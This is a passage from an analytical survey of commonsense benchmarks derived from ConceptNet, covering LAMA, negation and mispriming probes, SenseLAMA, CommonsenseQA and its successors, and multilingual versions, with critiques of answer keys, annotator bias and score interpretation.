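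The tail also had to be a single token, one entry in a model's list of words and word fragments. Predicting several tokens requires extra settings, such as how to compare answers of different lengths, and Petroni and colleagues thought these would obscure what they were measuring. They restricted the answers to about 21,000 tokens that all the tested models shared, because a longer list makes it harder to rank the right word first.

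These rules exclude phrases such as *catching fish* and single words that are too rare to be on the shared list. The dataset card *LAMA* on the Hugging Face website gives 29,774 ConceptNet items, more than twice as many as the paper scored, probably because many of the answers were not on the shared list. The exclusions probably affect some relations more than others. Places and properties often have one-word names, but a reason for going to a shop is more likely to be a phrase such as *buy food*. LAMA therefore covers plans and purposes only when they are expressed in a single word.

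### When several answers fit

For each item, the model ranks the roughly 21,000 tokens by how probable they are in the blank. LAMA's main measure is precision at one, the share of items for which the answer key ranks first. Precision at ten is the share for which the key ranks anywhere in the top ten.

The pond item shows how a true answer can count as wrong. These are the top five answers from BERT-large, the larger version of a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words. The probabilities are converted from the logarithms Petroni and colleagues printed.

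| Rank | "A pond is for ___" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | swimming | 27% |
| 2 | fishing | 25% |
| 3 | bathing | 14% |
| 4 | fish (answer key) | 6% |
| 5 | recreation | 5% |

All five answers are reasonable, and *fishing* is arguably better than the one in the key. With this ranking, the item scores 0 for precision at one and 1 for precision at ten.

Petroni and colleagues anticipated the problem and, before ranking the answers, removed any other tails their data listed for the same head and relation. If the data contained (pond, UsedFor, swimming), *swimming* would be removed and *fishing* would move up. But *fish* would come first only if the data also listed fishing and bathing. This method still treats missing triples as false, the same unsound inference that affects distractors. In a cloze item, the whole vocabulary serves as unchecked distractors.

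The paper prints ten randomly chosen ConceptNet items with BERT-large's answers. The expected answer ranks first in only one, "Ravens can fly". Several of the other nine top answers are at least as good as the expected ones: birds have *wings* (expected: feathers), viruses sometimes cause *disease* (infection), typing requires *patience* (speed) and skills can be *acquired* (taught). Ten items are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest it is common.

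Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) criticised LAMA for this reason in *Common Sense Beyond English*, pointing out that birds also have legs and eyes. They took true sentences from OMCS and made four false versions of each by replacing one to three words. In one example, the true sentence gives the effect of reading the news as learning about the world, and a false version gives it as lying about the world. A model chooses correctly if it gives the true sentence the highest probability. This format also allows answers of more than one word. In English, a multilingual version of BERT chose correctly 63.6% of the time and the stronger XLM-R 90.0%, while guessing would score 20%.

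Those scores are much higher than LAMA's, although both tests draw on the same volunteers' sentences. Lin and colleagues' format probably makes the task too easy. They chose the replacement words from a language model's predictions ranked between 200th and 300th, so another model trained on similar text would tend to assign the false sentences low probability too.

### The original scores

In 2019, BERT-large scored 19.2% on the ConceptNet items and the smaller BERT-base 15.6%. Four other models, including two versions of ELMo, scored between 3.6% and 6.2%. Always giving the most common tail for the relation would have scored 4.8%. These figures are now of historical interest, and they depend on details of the set-up. BERT-large scored 15.2% when Rezaei and Blanco (2025) reran the test in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*.

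Petroni and colleagues concluded that BERT-large recalled common sense about as well as encyclopedic facts. But in their Wikidata results, the score depended strongly on the number of possible answers. BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations that pair each head with one tail, such as a country and its capital, and 24.3% on relations where a head can have several tails and a tail several heads. Most ConceptNet relations are of the second kind, so a score of 19.2% on ConceptNet doesn't mean that the model lacked four fifths of the knowledge.

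Rephrasing a sentence can also change a model's score, as Petroni and colleagues found with some of their templates. They regarded their results as a lower bound on the knowledge in the models. Later researchers used programs to search for better wordings. Safavi and Koutra report that this raised scores on LAMA's facts, but that the search can also tailor the wording to the answers that are most often correct in the test.

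### Adding "not"

LAMA can overestimate what a model has learned as well as underestimate it, because a correct answer may not reflect knowledge of the fact being tested. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by inserting a negation into LAMA's sentences. If a model completes "Birds can ___" with *fly* because it has learned something about birds, it should complete "Birds cannot ___" differently. BERT-large predicted *fly* for both, with a higher probability in the negated sentence (about 74%, compared with 61%). It also predicted *dog* for both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___".

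Kassner and Schütze used 2,996 ConceptNet items that were easy to negate, mostly very short sentences. BERT-large gave the same top answer to the original and negated versions of 31.3% of them, and the original ELMo did so for 63.5%. Kassner and Schütze also compared the models' full rankings of the possible answers and found that negation changed them very little, with a correlation of 0.89 for BERT-large. Many words would be poor answers to either version, which tends to raise the correlation. But in a control experiment, rankings for two different questions about the same relation were generally less alike than those for a question and its negation.

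They concluded that the models could barely tell negated sentences from ordinary ones. This is too strong for the ConceptNet items, because BERT-large changed its top answer in more than two thirds of the pairs. A repeated answer is also not always a mistake. The published items "Typing is for ___" (key: fun) and "Prices may ___" (key: vary), for example, are still reasonable with the same answer after *not* is added.

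Rezaei and Blanco used a stricter measure, counting how often a model's top answer to the negated sentence was the original answer key. For BERT-large on ConceptNet, this was 4.05%. The figure is far below 31.3% partly because it leaves out items where the model repeated an answer that was wrong for the original sentence. They point out that a model could avoid this error entirely by answering at random whenever a sentence was negated, so a low error rate doesn't show that a model understands *not*.

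Newer models still have the trouble with negation that Kassner and Schütze found in earlier ones. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models and two commercial ones with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. None of the questions came from ConceptNet, so these percentages can't be compared with those for BERT.

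### Putting a misleading word in front

In their other alteration, Kassner and Schütze put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They called this mispriming, after priming in psychology, where one stimulus influences the response to the next. They used only items that BERT-large had originally answered correctly, so its score started at 100%. The table shows how far the score fell on the 146 ConceptNet items. The examples come from LAMA's Wikidata part.

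| What comes before the sentence | Example | Fall in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___ | 52.1 |
| The answer to another item with the same relation | Somalia? Munich is located in ___ | 59.6 |
| A word the model had ranked high, but clearly below the right answer | Prussia? Munich is located in ___ | 82.9 |
| The same word, followed by 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." | Prussia? […] Munich is located in ___ | 70.6 |

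With the most misleading words, BERT-large still answered only about 25 of the 146 items correctly. Even a random word made it lose half of its correct answers on ConceptNet, compared with an eighth to about a quarter on the Wikidata items.

Part of the fall comes from items with more than one valid answer. Kassner and Schütze removed misleading words that were also correct answers, but they missed some. The published items include "Recovered? Aluminium can be ___" (key: recycled), "Problems? Sometimes learning causes ___" (key: pain) and "Money? Success requires extra ___" (key: effort). A model that repeats the first word in these items replaces one true answer with another. Even *talk* is true of some birds. Kassner and Schütze also assumed that people would ignore the extra word, but reported no test of this.

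Still, the results are hard to explain if BERT-large was looking up a stored fact. Kassner and Schütze suggest that it mostly matched the sentence to similar ones it had seen, and Petroni and colleagues had already warned that it might have learned only which words occur together. The list of items that BERT-large originally got right supports this. It includes the eel sentence, for which the model received credit under AtLocation. It also includes three sentences about what learning, listening and lying sometimes cause. The expected answer to all three is *pain*, so the model seems to have been repeating a stock answer rather than recalling three separate facts.

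LAMA's format adds to the difficulty because a model cannot decline to answer. Kassner and Schütze found no probability threshold that separated good answers from bad ones, so a correct guess looks the same as a fact the model has learned.

### Word senses and more possible answers

LAMA inherits the ambiguity of ConceptNet's entries. *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2022) introduces SenseLAMA, a version whose possible answers are the 117,659 word senses in WordNet, over five times as many as LAMA allows. Some of these have names of more than one word, such as *computer keyboard*.

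BERT's vocabulary has no separate entries for word senses, so Loureiro and Jorge added them without training the model further. Each new entry is the average of the numerical representations that BERT produced from examples and definitions of the word in that sense. For a sentence about what a mouse is made of, ordinary BERT's top predictions were *wood*, *clay* and *bone*. The modified model predicted *round bone*, *bone* and *leg* when the rodent was specified, and a type of plastic and two kinds of glass when the computer device was specified.

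SenseLAMA has 3,541 ConceptNet items, which a program matched to senses. On these, the modified BERT-large ranked the answer key first 4.6% of the time and in the top ten 18.1% of the time. In an easier set, limited to 1,032 items and 4,960 common senses, the figures were 13.9% and 43.5%. The results for the easier set vary greatly by relation:

| Relation | Items | Key ranked first | Key in top ten |
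|---|---|---|---|
| PartOf | 33 | 36.4% | 75.8% |
| MotivatedByGoal | 37 | 29.7% | 67.6% |
| IsA | 120 | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| AtLocation | 328 | 14.0% | 47.0% |
| UsedFor | 162 | 7.4% | 36.4% |
| Causes | 38 | 5.3% | 34.2% |
| HasSubevent | 57 | 3.5% | 19.3% |

The drop from LAMA's 19.2% to 4.6% doesn't mean that BERT knew less than it had seemed to, because the items differ and the correct answer competes with many more candidates. Specifying the sense removes one source of unfairness but makes the penalty for near misses worse. When the list of answers contains *wood*, *redwood* and *yellowwood*, a model can be marked wrong for an answer that is slightly too specific. Loureiro and Jorge recommend the top-ten figure for this reason, and for UsedFor it is almost five times the top-one figure.

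They also tested whether BERT's answers depend on the relation or only on the association between head and tail. Their comparison method ignored the sentence and chose the sense whose representation was closest to that of the head. An earlier study had found that a similar method could beat BERT on LAMA. On the easier ConceptNet set, the comparison method ranked the correct sense first only 3.1% of the time, compared with 10.2% for BERT when it was given the whole sentence. Both were tested without the definition of the head, which had helped BERT in the main results. On items from WordNet, which are mostly about how words are related, the comparison method did better than BERT, at 26.1% to 21.2%. BERT was therefore making some use of the content of the ConceptNet sentences, which one might doubt from Kassner and Schütze's results alone.

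### Naming the relation instead

LAMA always hides the tail. Petroni and colleagues chose not to hide the relation because it usually takes several words to express and can be worded in many ways. A model that follows instructions can avoid this difficulty by choosing from a list of labels. In *Navigating Semantic Relations*, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the head and tail of a ConceptNet triple and asked how the two were related. They tested 100 random English triples for each relation, with two kinds of prompt.

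One prompt gave the name and definition of every relation and asked the model to rank the best ten, five, three or one. An answer scored 1 if the correct relation came first, 0.63 if it came second, 0.5 if third, and so on. For most pairs, the correct relation did not come first. Average scores were similar for the longer lists but fell considerably when the model could name only one relation. The scoring itself produces a fall, because a correct relation in second place scores 0.63 on a list of three and nothing on a list of one, but Gawin and colleagues treat the fall as a weakness of the model.

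The other prompt replaced the relation names with "Relation 1", "Relation 2" and so on, and illustrated each with three example pairs that gpt-4o-mini had written earlier. This was meant to keep the model from repeating memorised triples, since ConceptNet is freely available and may have been in its training data. Agreement with ConceptNet, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 normally means chance), was 0.094 when the model chose from all the relations and 0.385 when it chose from five. Some of that improvement comes from easier guessing. If kappa was calculated over all of ConceptNet's 35 or so relations, picking at random from five options that include the right one would score about 0.18. With the full list, the model chose IsA more often than the correct relation for 13 of the relations.

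Gawin and colleagues conclude that the model falls well short of human common sense. But they didn't test any people, who would probably also do badly. The triple (net, UsedFor, catching fish) would be just as true with CapableOf, because a net can catch fish, and RelatedTo is true of almost any pair in the graph. ConceptNet can store several relations between the same two phrases, but the test accepts only one. A person who understands what nets do could still choose the wrong label if they didn't know ConceptNet's conventions.

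The definitions in the first prompt explain some of those conventions. When the relations are unnamed, the model has to infer the conventions from three examples, which tests pattern-finding as much as knowledge of the world. The examples are clear, typical cases, whereas the test pairs are random ConceptNet entries, some of them odd. Many of the relations, such as Antonym, are about words, so a good score on them would be weak evidence of common sense.

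Hiding the names makes memorisation less useful but doesn't rule it out, because a model that has memorised a triple could still match its relation to the examples. A high score might therefore reflect memorised ConceptNet triples, and a low one might reflect only unfamiliarity with ConceptNet's labels. The individual mistakes would be more informative than the overall score. Choosing CapableOf for the net is harmless, but answering that a car is part of a wheel is a factual error about cars.

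## CommonsenseQA: multiple-choice questions from ConceptNet

A model taking the LAMA test can be marked wrong for answering that a pond is for *fishing*, because the answer key is *fish*. Multiple-choice questions avoid this by limiting the answers, but they need distractors (wrong answers), and a triple's absence from ConceptNet is poor evidence that it is false. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) avoids this second problem by taking most of its distractors from triples that ConceptNet does contain.

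The CommonsenseQA test has 12,247 questions with five options each. It is widely used. *VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models all report scores on it.

### From triples to questions

Talmor and colleagues first discarded most of ConceptNet. They kept 22 relations, dropping vague ones such as RelatedTo and ones that other researchers had already studied closely, such as IsA. They also dropped triples with a phrase that was longer than four words or not in English, and triples whose head and tail were spelled nearly the same. This left 236,208 triples. The paper describes no filter for weight, truth or stereotypes, so the people who wrote and checked the questions had to catch such problems.

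A program then grouped the triples into about 43,000 question sets, containing roughly 130,000 triples. Each set has one head, one relation and three different tails, so the grouping excludes any triple whose head has fewer than three tails for that relation.

Crowdworkers saw the head and the three tails, but not the relation, and wrote one question for each tail. Each question had to mention the head and fit that tail but not the other two. The instructions ruled out words closely tied to the answer, such as *open* when the answer was *door*. The crowdworker then added two more distractors to each question. One came from the other tails that ConceptNet lists for the same head and relation. The crowdworker made up the other, which was supposed to look plausible but be easy for a person to reject.

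Two other crowdworkers tried to answer each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept it if at least one of them chose the answer marked as correct. This removed 15% of the questions. They also accepted only writers who had at least 75% of their questions pass this check. Of 16,242 questions, 12,247 remained, at a cost of 33 cents each.

The check was lenient. If both checkers had guessed at random among the five options, 36% of questions would have passed, because the chance that both miss the keyed answer is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A question also passed when only one checker chose the keyed answer, although disagreement can mean that two options fit.

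### One question set: the river

The paper illustrates the procedure with the head *river*, the relation AtLocation and the tails *waterfall*, *bridge* and *valley*. The questions are shortened here.

| Question | Answer key | Other tails in the set | Added distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where on a river can an upright cup catch water on a sunny day? | waterfall | bridge, valley | pebble, mountain |
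| Where on a river can you watch water fall and stay dry? | bridge | waterfall, valley | stream, bottom |
| Where are you if you cross a river with wet feet and a dry body? | valley | waterfall, bridge | bank, island |

ConceptNet lists all three tails as true of rivers, so a model that had memorised the triples could not choose between them. The writer supplied the knowledge needed to choose, for example that a person on a bridge stays dry. In this kind of test, the graph provides the subject and most of the options, but often does not contain the fact being tested.

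The writers also corrected some of ConceptNet's odd relations in their questions. Under ConceptNet's definition of AtLocation, the first triple places a river at a waterfall. The writer, who didn't see the relation, asked instead about a waterfall on a river, which makes more sense.

The third question is much weaker. Wet feet rule out the bridge and a dry body rules out the waterfall, which leaves *valley*, but few people would give that answer without seeing the options. With *bank* and *island* added, it is hard to say why *valley* is best, since someone wading ashore is also at the bank. The writer had to exclude only two tails when composing the question, and each distractor added later could also be a good answer.

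The similar options make the test harder. After training on other CommonsenseQA questions, BERT-large scored 55.9%. It scored 92.3% when Talmor and colleagues replaced the distractors with random phrases from ConceptNet. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from telling related answers apart, and an answer key is also most open to dispute when the answers are related.

### Places, causes and very little time

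Nearly half of the questions grew out of a single relation.

| Relation | Share of questions | Example (some shortened) | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 47.3% | Where would I not want a fox? | hen house |
| Causes | 17.3% | What is the hopeful result of going to see a play? | being entertained |
| CapableOf | 9.4% | Why would a person put flowers in a room with dirty gym socks? | smell good |
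| Antonym | 8.5% | What kind of trip might make up for a very bad flight? | first class |
| HasSubevent | 3.6% | How does a person begin to attract another person? | kiss |
| HasPrerequisite | 3.3% | What should I do before the drink I am tilting spills? | open mouth |

CausesDesire, Desires, PartOf and HasProperty account for another 6.6%, and the remaining 12 relations share 4%.

These proportions differ from ConceptNet's. In Shen and Kejriwal's sample of the graph, UsedFor had almost three times as many triples as AtLocation. But UsedFor is not among the ten most common relations in CommonsenseQA, so it can account for at most 1.2% of the questions. The CommonsenseQA paper gives no reason for this. The test makes little direct use of UsedFor, even though the relation is large and was unusually accurate in Hwang and colleagues' ratings. It draws far more questions from Antonym, which they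 excluded as dictionary knowledge.

The range of subjects is also narrow. The 12,247 questions use 2,254 heads, an average of more than five questions per head. *Person*, *people* and *human*, which ConceptNet stores as separate entries, together account for 5.8% of the questions, or about 700.

A question isn't always about the relation it came from, because the writers were free to ask about something else. "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple but is about a social convention. The question about flowers and gym socks came from a CapableOf triple but is about a purpose.

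Talmor and colleagues analyzed 100 of the questions and noted the kinds of knowledge a person would use to answer each one. A question could fall into several categories.

| Kind of knowledge | Share of the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Where things are | 41% |
| Cause and effect | 23% |
| Parts of things | 23% |
| Purpose | 18% |
| Membership of a class | 17% |
| Social convention | 15% |
| Activities that go with something | 8% |
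| Definitions | 6% |
| Preconditions | 3% |

The writers broadened the test. Purpose and social convention are much more prominent in the questions than in the list of relations, and class membership appears even though IsA was excluded. Location is still the largest group, at close to AtLocation's share of the questions. *CommonsenseVIS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes CommonsenseQA as mainly a test of factual and physical relations, and the analysis broadly supports that description.

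The list has no heading for time, size or quantity. Causes and preconditions involve the order of events, but not how long something takes, how often it happens or at what time of day. A few such questions got in, including "How many hours are in a day?", which Talmor and colleagues classed as factual knowledge in a separate analysis. But ConceptNet has no relations for durations or comparisons, and nothing in the instructions encouraged writers to make up for that. A high score on CommonsenseQA is therefore almost no evidence that a model can compare durations, such as those of a shower and a holiday.

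### Ten people wrote most of the test

Ten of the 122 people who wrote questions produced more than 85% of the questions. Writers have habits, such as favourite phrasings or a typical way of making up a wrong answer. A model trained on some of a person's questions could use these habits to answer the rest.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this in four experiments with BERT-base on CommonsenseQA and two other datasets. The version of CommonsenseQA it used had 11,096 questions, and five people wrote about 70% of them.

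The first experiment added to each question a code identifying its writer. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

In the second, the model had to tell from a question's text which of the five most productive writers had written it, if any. It did this very well for CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that were correct with the share of a writer's questions that it found, and a perfect score is 1.

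Next, Geva and colleagues removed all of one writer's questions from the training data and tested the model on them. Accuracy was higher than with a random selection of the same size for three of the five main writers, by up to 7.7 points, and lower for the other two, by up to 3.8. With groups of five minor writers, the results ranged from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher and varied widely between runs.

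Some people write easier questions than others, which could hide the writer's effect in the third experiment. Geva and colleagues therefore moved 10% to 30% of the removed writer's questions back into the training data, keeping its total size constant. For each of the five main writers, accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. If only the questions' difficulty mattered, training on a few of them should have made little difference.

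CommonsenseQA's design may also have masked the effect in the third experiment. Talmor and colleagues found that BERT-large scored 63.6% instead of 55.9% when no head appeared in both training and test questions. They suspected that after linking *river* with *waterfall*, a model is misled when another river question has a different answer. Removing a writer from the training data also removes many of these related questions, which could offset the disadvantage of an unfamiliar style.

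The evidence that BERT learned the writers' habits is therefore good, though not every experiment shows it. The main version of CommonsenseQA divides the questions at random, so the same few people wrote most of the questions in both the training and test sets. Models trained on it probably owe part of their scores to knowing how those people write. The effect should be smaller for a recent model that answers without such training, unless the questions were in the text it learned from. But the test would still reflect what about ten people thought was obvious.

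### Faulty and ambiguous questions

Qian and colleagues found 29 problem questions while preparing a new version of the test. They worked with the validation set, the tenth of the questions that researchers normally use because the answers to the official test questions are not public. The 29 are about 2.4% of that set. Two of them show how differently questions can fail:

- "What do you need to wear when hiking?" has the answer key *shin splints*, which are a pain in the lower leg. The distractors are *cast iron stomach*, *physical exertion*, *adventure* and *fatigue*. ConceptNet may well list shin splints as something hiking causes, which would be true. The writer apparently took them for a piece of equipment.
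- "Where may you be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop?" has the key *Iowa*, with *England*, *town*, *desert* and *Kentucky* as distractors. The writer was perhaps thinking of Iowa's pig farms. But *town* is a better answer, and *corner shop* is a British expression.

A model can still get the first question right by elimination, because nobody can wear any of the other options. In the second, a sensible person has no good reason to choose the answer marked correct. In three other questions, the same word appears both as the answer marked correct and as a wrong option.

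Of the 29, one has only a misspelling of *briefcase*, and a few others are just awkwardly worded. But Qian and colleagues came across these problems while writing new options, so 2.4% is more likely to be too low than too high.

Talmor and colleagues had already published the pork chop question as an example of one that was difficult for BERT-large. They classed it as "bad granularity", meaning that the key is more specific than one of the distractors. Another question in this group asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The key is *child's room* and one distractor is *own home*, but a car in the child's room is also in the home. The group made up 31% of the 100 questions they examined, and BERT-large got 35.4% of it right. Some of what they counted as weakness in the model is better described as disagreement with the answer key.

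In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) had people rate how plausible each option was instead of picking one. They collected 5,000 ratings for 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a test built from ATOMIC. For more than 20% of the questions, the option with the highest rating was not the one marked correct. People were also more likely to disagree about the best answer when the top two options had similar ratings. The 20% covers both tests together, so the figure for CommonsenseQA alone could be higher or lower.

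#### Questions that need no common sense

Some questions have a correct answer key but test something other than common sense. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis found widespread problems with question quality in a survey of more than a hundred commonsense benchmarks. Davis also argued that many of the tests include a substantial share of questions about encyclopedic or specialist knowledge, and blamed this on a vague idea of what common sense is.

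*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes common sense, which people typically pick up from their own experience and take for granted, from "referenced" knowledge, which comes from sources such as schooling, laws, definitions or science. Three postgraduate researchers who worked on common sense classified 100 CommonsenseQA questions and judged that 27% rested on referenced knowledge, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

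The line is hard to draw. For example, children both see that rain falls from clouds and learn it at school. Do and colleagues quote an opposing view from Davis's survey, that the boundaries are so vague that making them precise would be "wasted effort". On that view, CommonsenseQA should be described as a test of general knowledge about the world.

The distinction would matter more if models did much worse on the commonsense questions. Do and colleagues tested four models on 300 questions. Gemini-Pro scored 75.5% on the commonsense questions and 80.6% on the referenced ones. The gap was about 7 points for Llama 2 and Mixtral, but only 1 point for ChatGPT. Do and colleagues concluded that common sense is harder for models than recalling facts. The sample is too small to establish this. The published percentages imply that only 67 of the questions were referenced ones, so a gap of 5 to 7 points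 is not much larger than one would expect by chance.

### What a score near the human figure means

In 2018, BERT-large scored highest among models, at 55.9%, followed by OpenAI's first GPT model at 45.5%. Guessing would score 20%, and people scored 88.9%. Talmor and colleagues estimated that even with 100,000 training questions, BERT-large would reach only about 75%.

Models closed the gap without a much larger set of questions. By 2024, several small open models scored above 75% on the validation questions after seeing seven worked examples. Qian and colleagues measured 76.3% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B, 83.9% for SeaLLM v2.5 and 87.8% for OpenChat 3.5. Much more capable models have appeared since, so a near-human score is no longer remarkable.

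The human figure is a rough estimate from 100 questions, each answered by five people, with the majority's choice counted as the answer. With so few questions, the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 83% and 95%. A majority of five will also usually do better than one person. OpenChat's 87.8% therefore doesn't show that it performs better or worse than humans.

Above roughly the human level, a higher score is also no longer good evidence of more common sense. On about 11% of the questions, the majority of people disagreed with the answer key. Sometimes they were presumably careless, and sometimes the key was wrong or no better than another option. A model that scores 95% has to agree with the key on many of these questions. It could do so by being more careful, but also by having picked up the question writers' habits or memorised the answers.

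Qian and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by changing the answer options. They had a language model suggest new right and wrong answers for each question, asked experts to check them, and drew a fresh selection for each run. The average score across 15 models fell from 73.3% to 69.1%, and OpenChat's fell from 87.8% to 81.3%. Reordering the original options made no difference on average.

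A fall of four points is consistent with some memorisation, but the new options may also be worse. In the example that Qian and colleagues gave the language model, the question is where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The original correct answer is *bank*. The example lists an office building among the right answers and a museum among the wrong ones, although museums need security at the door too. If many of the new options are like this, a model could lose points without having memorised anything. Even if memorisation caused the whole fall, the result suggests that most of the models' correct answers did not depend on having seen the exact options.

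Removing the faulty questions would make scores easier to interpret, but it might not change which models do best. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared four other commonsense tests with corrected or reworded versions, using 23 open models. In three of the four cases, the models ranked in much the same order on both versions. The revised tests were also no better at predicting how the models did on eight other tasks, such as recognising indirect requests or tracking what a person falsely believes. Both versions gave consistent predictions for only a few of these tasks. CommonsenseQA was not among the tests, but it is unlikely to predict performance on these tasks much better.

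### CommonsenseQA 2.0: ConceptNet as a source of topics

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) replaced the question sets with a game. A player wrote a yes/no question or a statement, saw a model's answer, and marked it right or wrong. The player earned 5 points if the model was wrong and 3 if it was right. When the model was wrong, the player also earned 4 points for using a suggested topic and another 4 for using a suggested phrase. Given the topic *playing card* and the phrase *is capable of*, one player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese".

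| | CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What ConceptNet supplies | The subject, the answer key and three of the four distractors | The topic, and practice questions for the opposing model |
| Source of the relations | 22 relations from ConceptNet | 33 phrases chosen by the researchers |
| Format | Five options | Yes or no |
| Questions kept | 12,247 of 16,242 | 14,343 of 144,682 |
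| Who wrote most of them | 10 people wrote over 85% | 55 people wrote over 85% |
| Human score | 88.9% | 94.1% |

ConceptNet no longer determines the answers. It supplies the topics, which are its 1,875 highest-ranked entries, but the questions are not based on its triples. The triples are used only to train the opponent, a version of RoBERTa. Templates turned them into 73,000 yes/no questions. For example, (wheel, PartOf, car) became "a wheel is part of a car".

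This let Talmor and colleagues ask about things that ConceptNet leaves out. Their phrases included *before*, *after*, *larger than*, *almost never* and *done in this order*. In a sample of 110 questions, 16.4% compared two things and 10% needed some understanding of time. The yes/no format also needs no distractors, but a model can now score 50% by guessing.

The researchers retrained the opponent five times on the players' questions, which made the game progressively harder. Over that period, the best models' accuracy on newly written questions fell from 74% to 66%. In the final test, the best model scored 70.2%. GPT-3 scored 52.9%, barely above chance, but it was given only five examples, while the leading models had trained on thousands.

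Talmor and colleagues also wrote small variations on 60 of the questions, such as whether a bird has wings, one wing or three. The best model answered 68.8% of all these questions correctly, but it got every version right for only 18.3% of the 60. CommonsenseQA's format includes no such consistency check.

The new method sometimes produced wrong answer keys. Other players voted on the answers, and a simple statistical model combined their votes into a key. The researchers compared the keys that passed the filter with their own labels and found that 92% were correct. They then took further steps to improve quality, but some wrong keys probably remain.

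The scoring also rewarded obscure facts, since these are an easy way to beat a model. Talmor and colleagues removed 421 questions whose wording closely matched a web page, but about a quarter of the questions they analysed still depended on little-known facts, such as whether a male seahorse can give birth (it can) or how electrons and mesons compare in size. Of the 100 questions that Do and colleagues classified, 56% depended on referenced knowledge, twice the share they found in the original CommonsenseQA.

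## mCSQA: ConceptNet questions in several languages

CommonsenseQA is in English, but ConceptNet has entries in hundreds of languages. Translating the English questions is the easiest way to test a model in another language, but it makes some of them unanswerable. One question asks how to make a cake, with the options *roast*, *broil*, *grill*, *toast* and *bake*, and a translation program turns all five into the same Japanese verb. In *mCSQA*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) therefore built new questions for each of eight languages, using ConceptNet's entries in that language. They adapted the procedure from CommonsenseQA and its Japanese counterpart, JCommonsenseQA.

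### JCommonsenseQA

Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata (2022), in *JGLUE*, built JCommonsenseQA from ConceptNet's Japanese triples. Like CommonsenseQA, it starts from question sets, which CommonsenseQA builds using only forward queries that start from a head and collect tails. Kurihara and colleagues added backward queries, which start from a tail and collect heads. For the AtLocation relation, a forward query from *bullet train* finds places such as *station*, and a backward query from *station* finds things such as *bullet train*, *timetable* and *ticket gate*. The two kinds of query produced 43,566 question sets.

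Kurihara and colleagues noticed that some distractors in CommonsenseQA were also correct answers. They took 7,500 question sets at random and used a dictionary and crowdworkers to remove those in which two options were synonyms or different spellings of one word, leaving 5,920. Crowdworkers then wrote a question and two more distractors for each set. Three people answered every question, and at least two had to choose the intended answer for it to pass. If all three had guessed at random, about 10% of questions would have passed, compared with 36% under CommonsenseQA's check.

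People scored 98.8% on the finished test of 11,249 questions, ten points above the human score on CommonsenseQA. The best model scored 84.9%. The stricter checks probably explain some of the high human score, but it is also high partly because the test consists mostly of questions that crowdworkers from the same platform had already answered correctly.

### Questions written by GPT-3.5

Sakai and colleagues gave most of the human work to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which cut the cost per question from CommonsenseQA's 33 cents to 0.2 cents. They worked in five steps:

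1. A program collects question sets with forward and backward queries. It drops sets in which ConceptNet lists two options as synonyms or one option contains another, then picks 6,000 at random for each language.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a question that only one of the three options should answer, and does the same for the other two. The prompt is in the language of the test.
3. GPT-3.5 rewrites any question that sounds unnatural. It changed 3.5% of the Portuguese questions and 76.5% of the Japanese ones.
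4. GPT-3.5 adds two distractors after seeing the three options but not the question.
5. GPT-3.5 answers the finished question. If it chooses the key, the question stays in the test and counts as Easy. If it doesn't, two crowdworkers see the question together with its key and judge whether the answer follows. The question stays, as Hard, only if both approve.

The synonym filter is weaker than the Japanese one because it catches only the synonyms that ConceptNet lists. The fourth step can also add a correct answer by accident. Sakai and colleagues rely on crowdworkers to catch such cases, but the crowdworkers never see the Easy questions, which make up three quarters of the test. One Easy question, in Portuguese, is about how to show affection to a pet. The marked answer is *fazer carinho* (to stroke or cuddle), and one of the added distractors is *abraçar* (to hug).

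The crowdworkers missed some faults too. A Hard question in English asks which animal is known for being playful and agile. The key is *monkey*, but *lemur* is among the distractors. A French question asks which part of the body people use to pick up small objects. The key is *finger*, and the four distractors are the index, middle, ring and little fingers. Crowdworkers who know the key can easily approve it without considering whether another option is as good.

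### Too few triples, or mostly dictionary triples

The table compares the size of each language's vocabulary, as given by ConceptNet (2016), with the material that Sakai and colleagues could use.

| Language | Terms in ConceptNet | Question sets used | Questions in mCSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3,023,144 | 4,125 (all available) | 10,057 |
| English | 1,803,873 | 6,000 | 13,636 |
| German | 825,741 | 6,000 | 15,628 |
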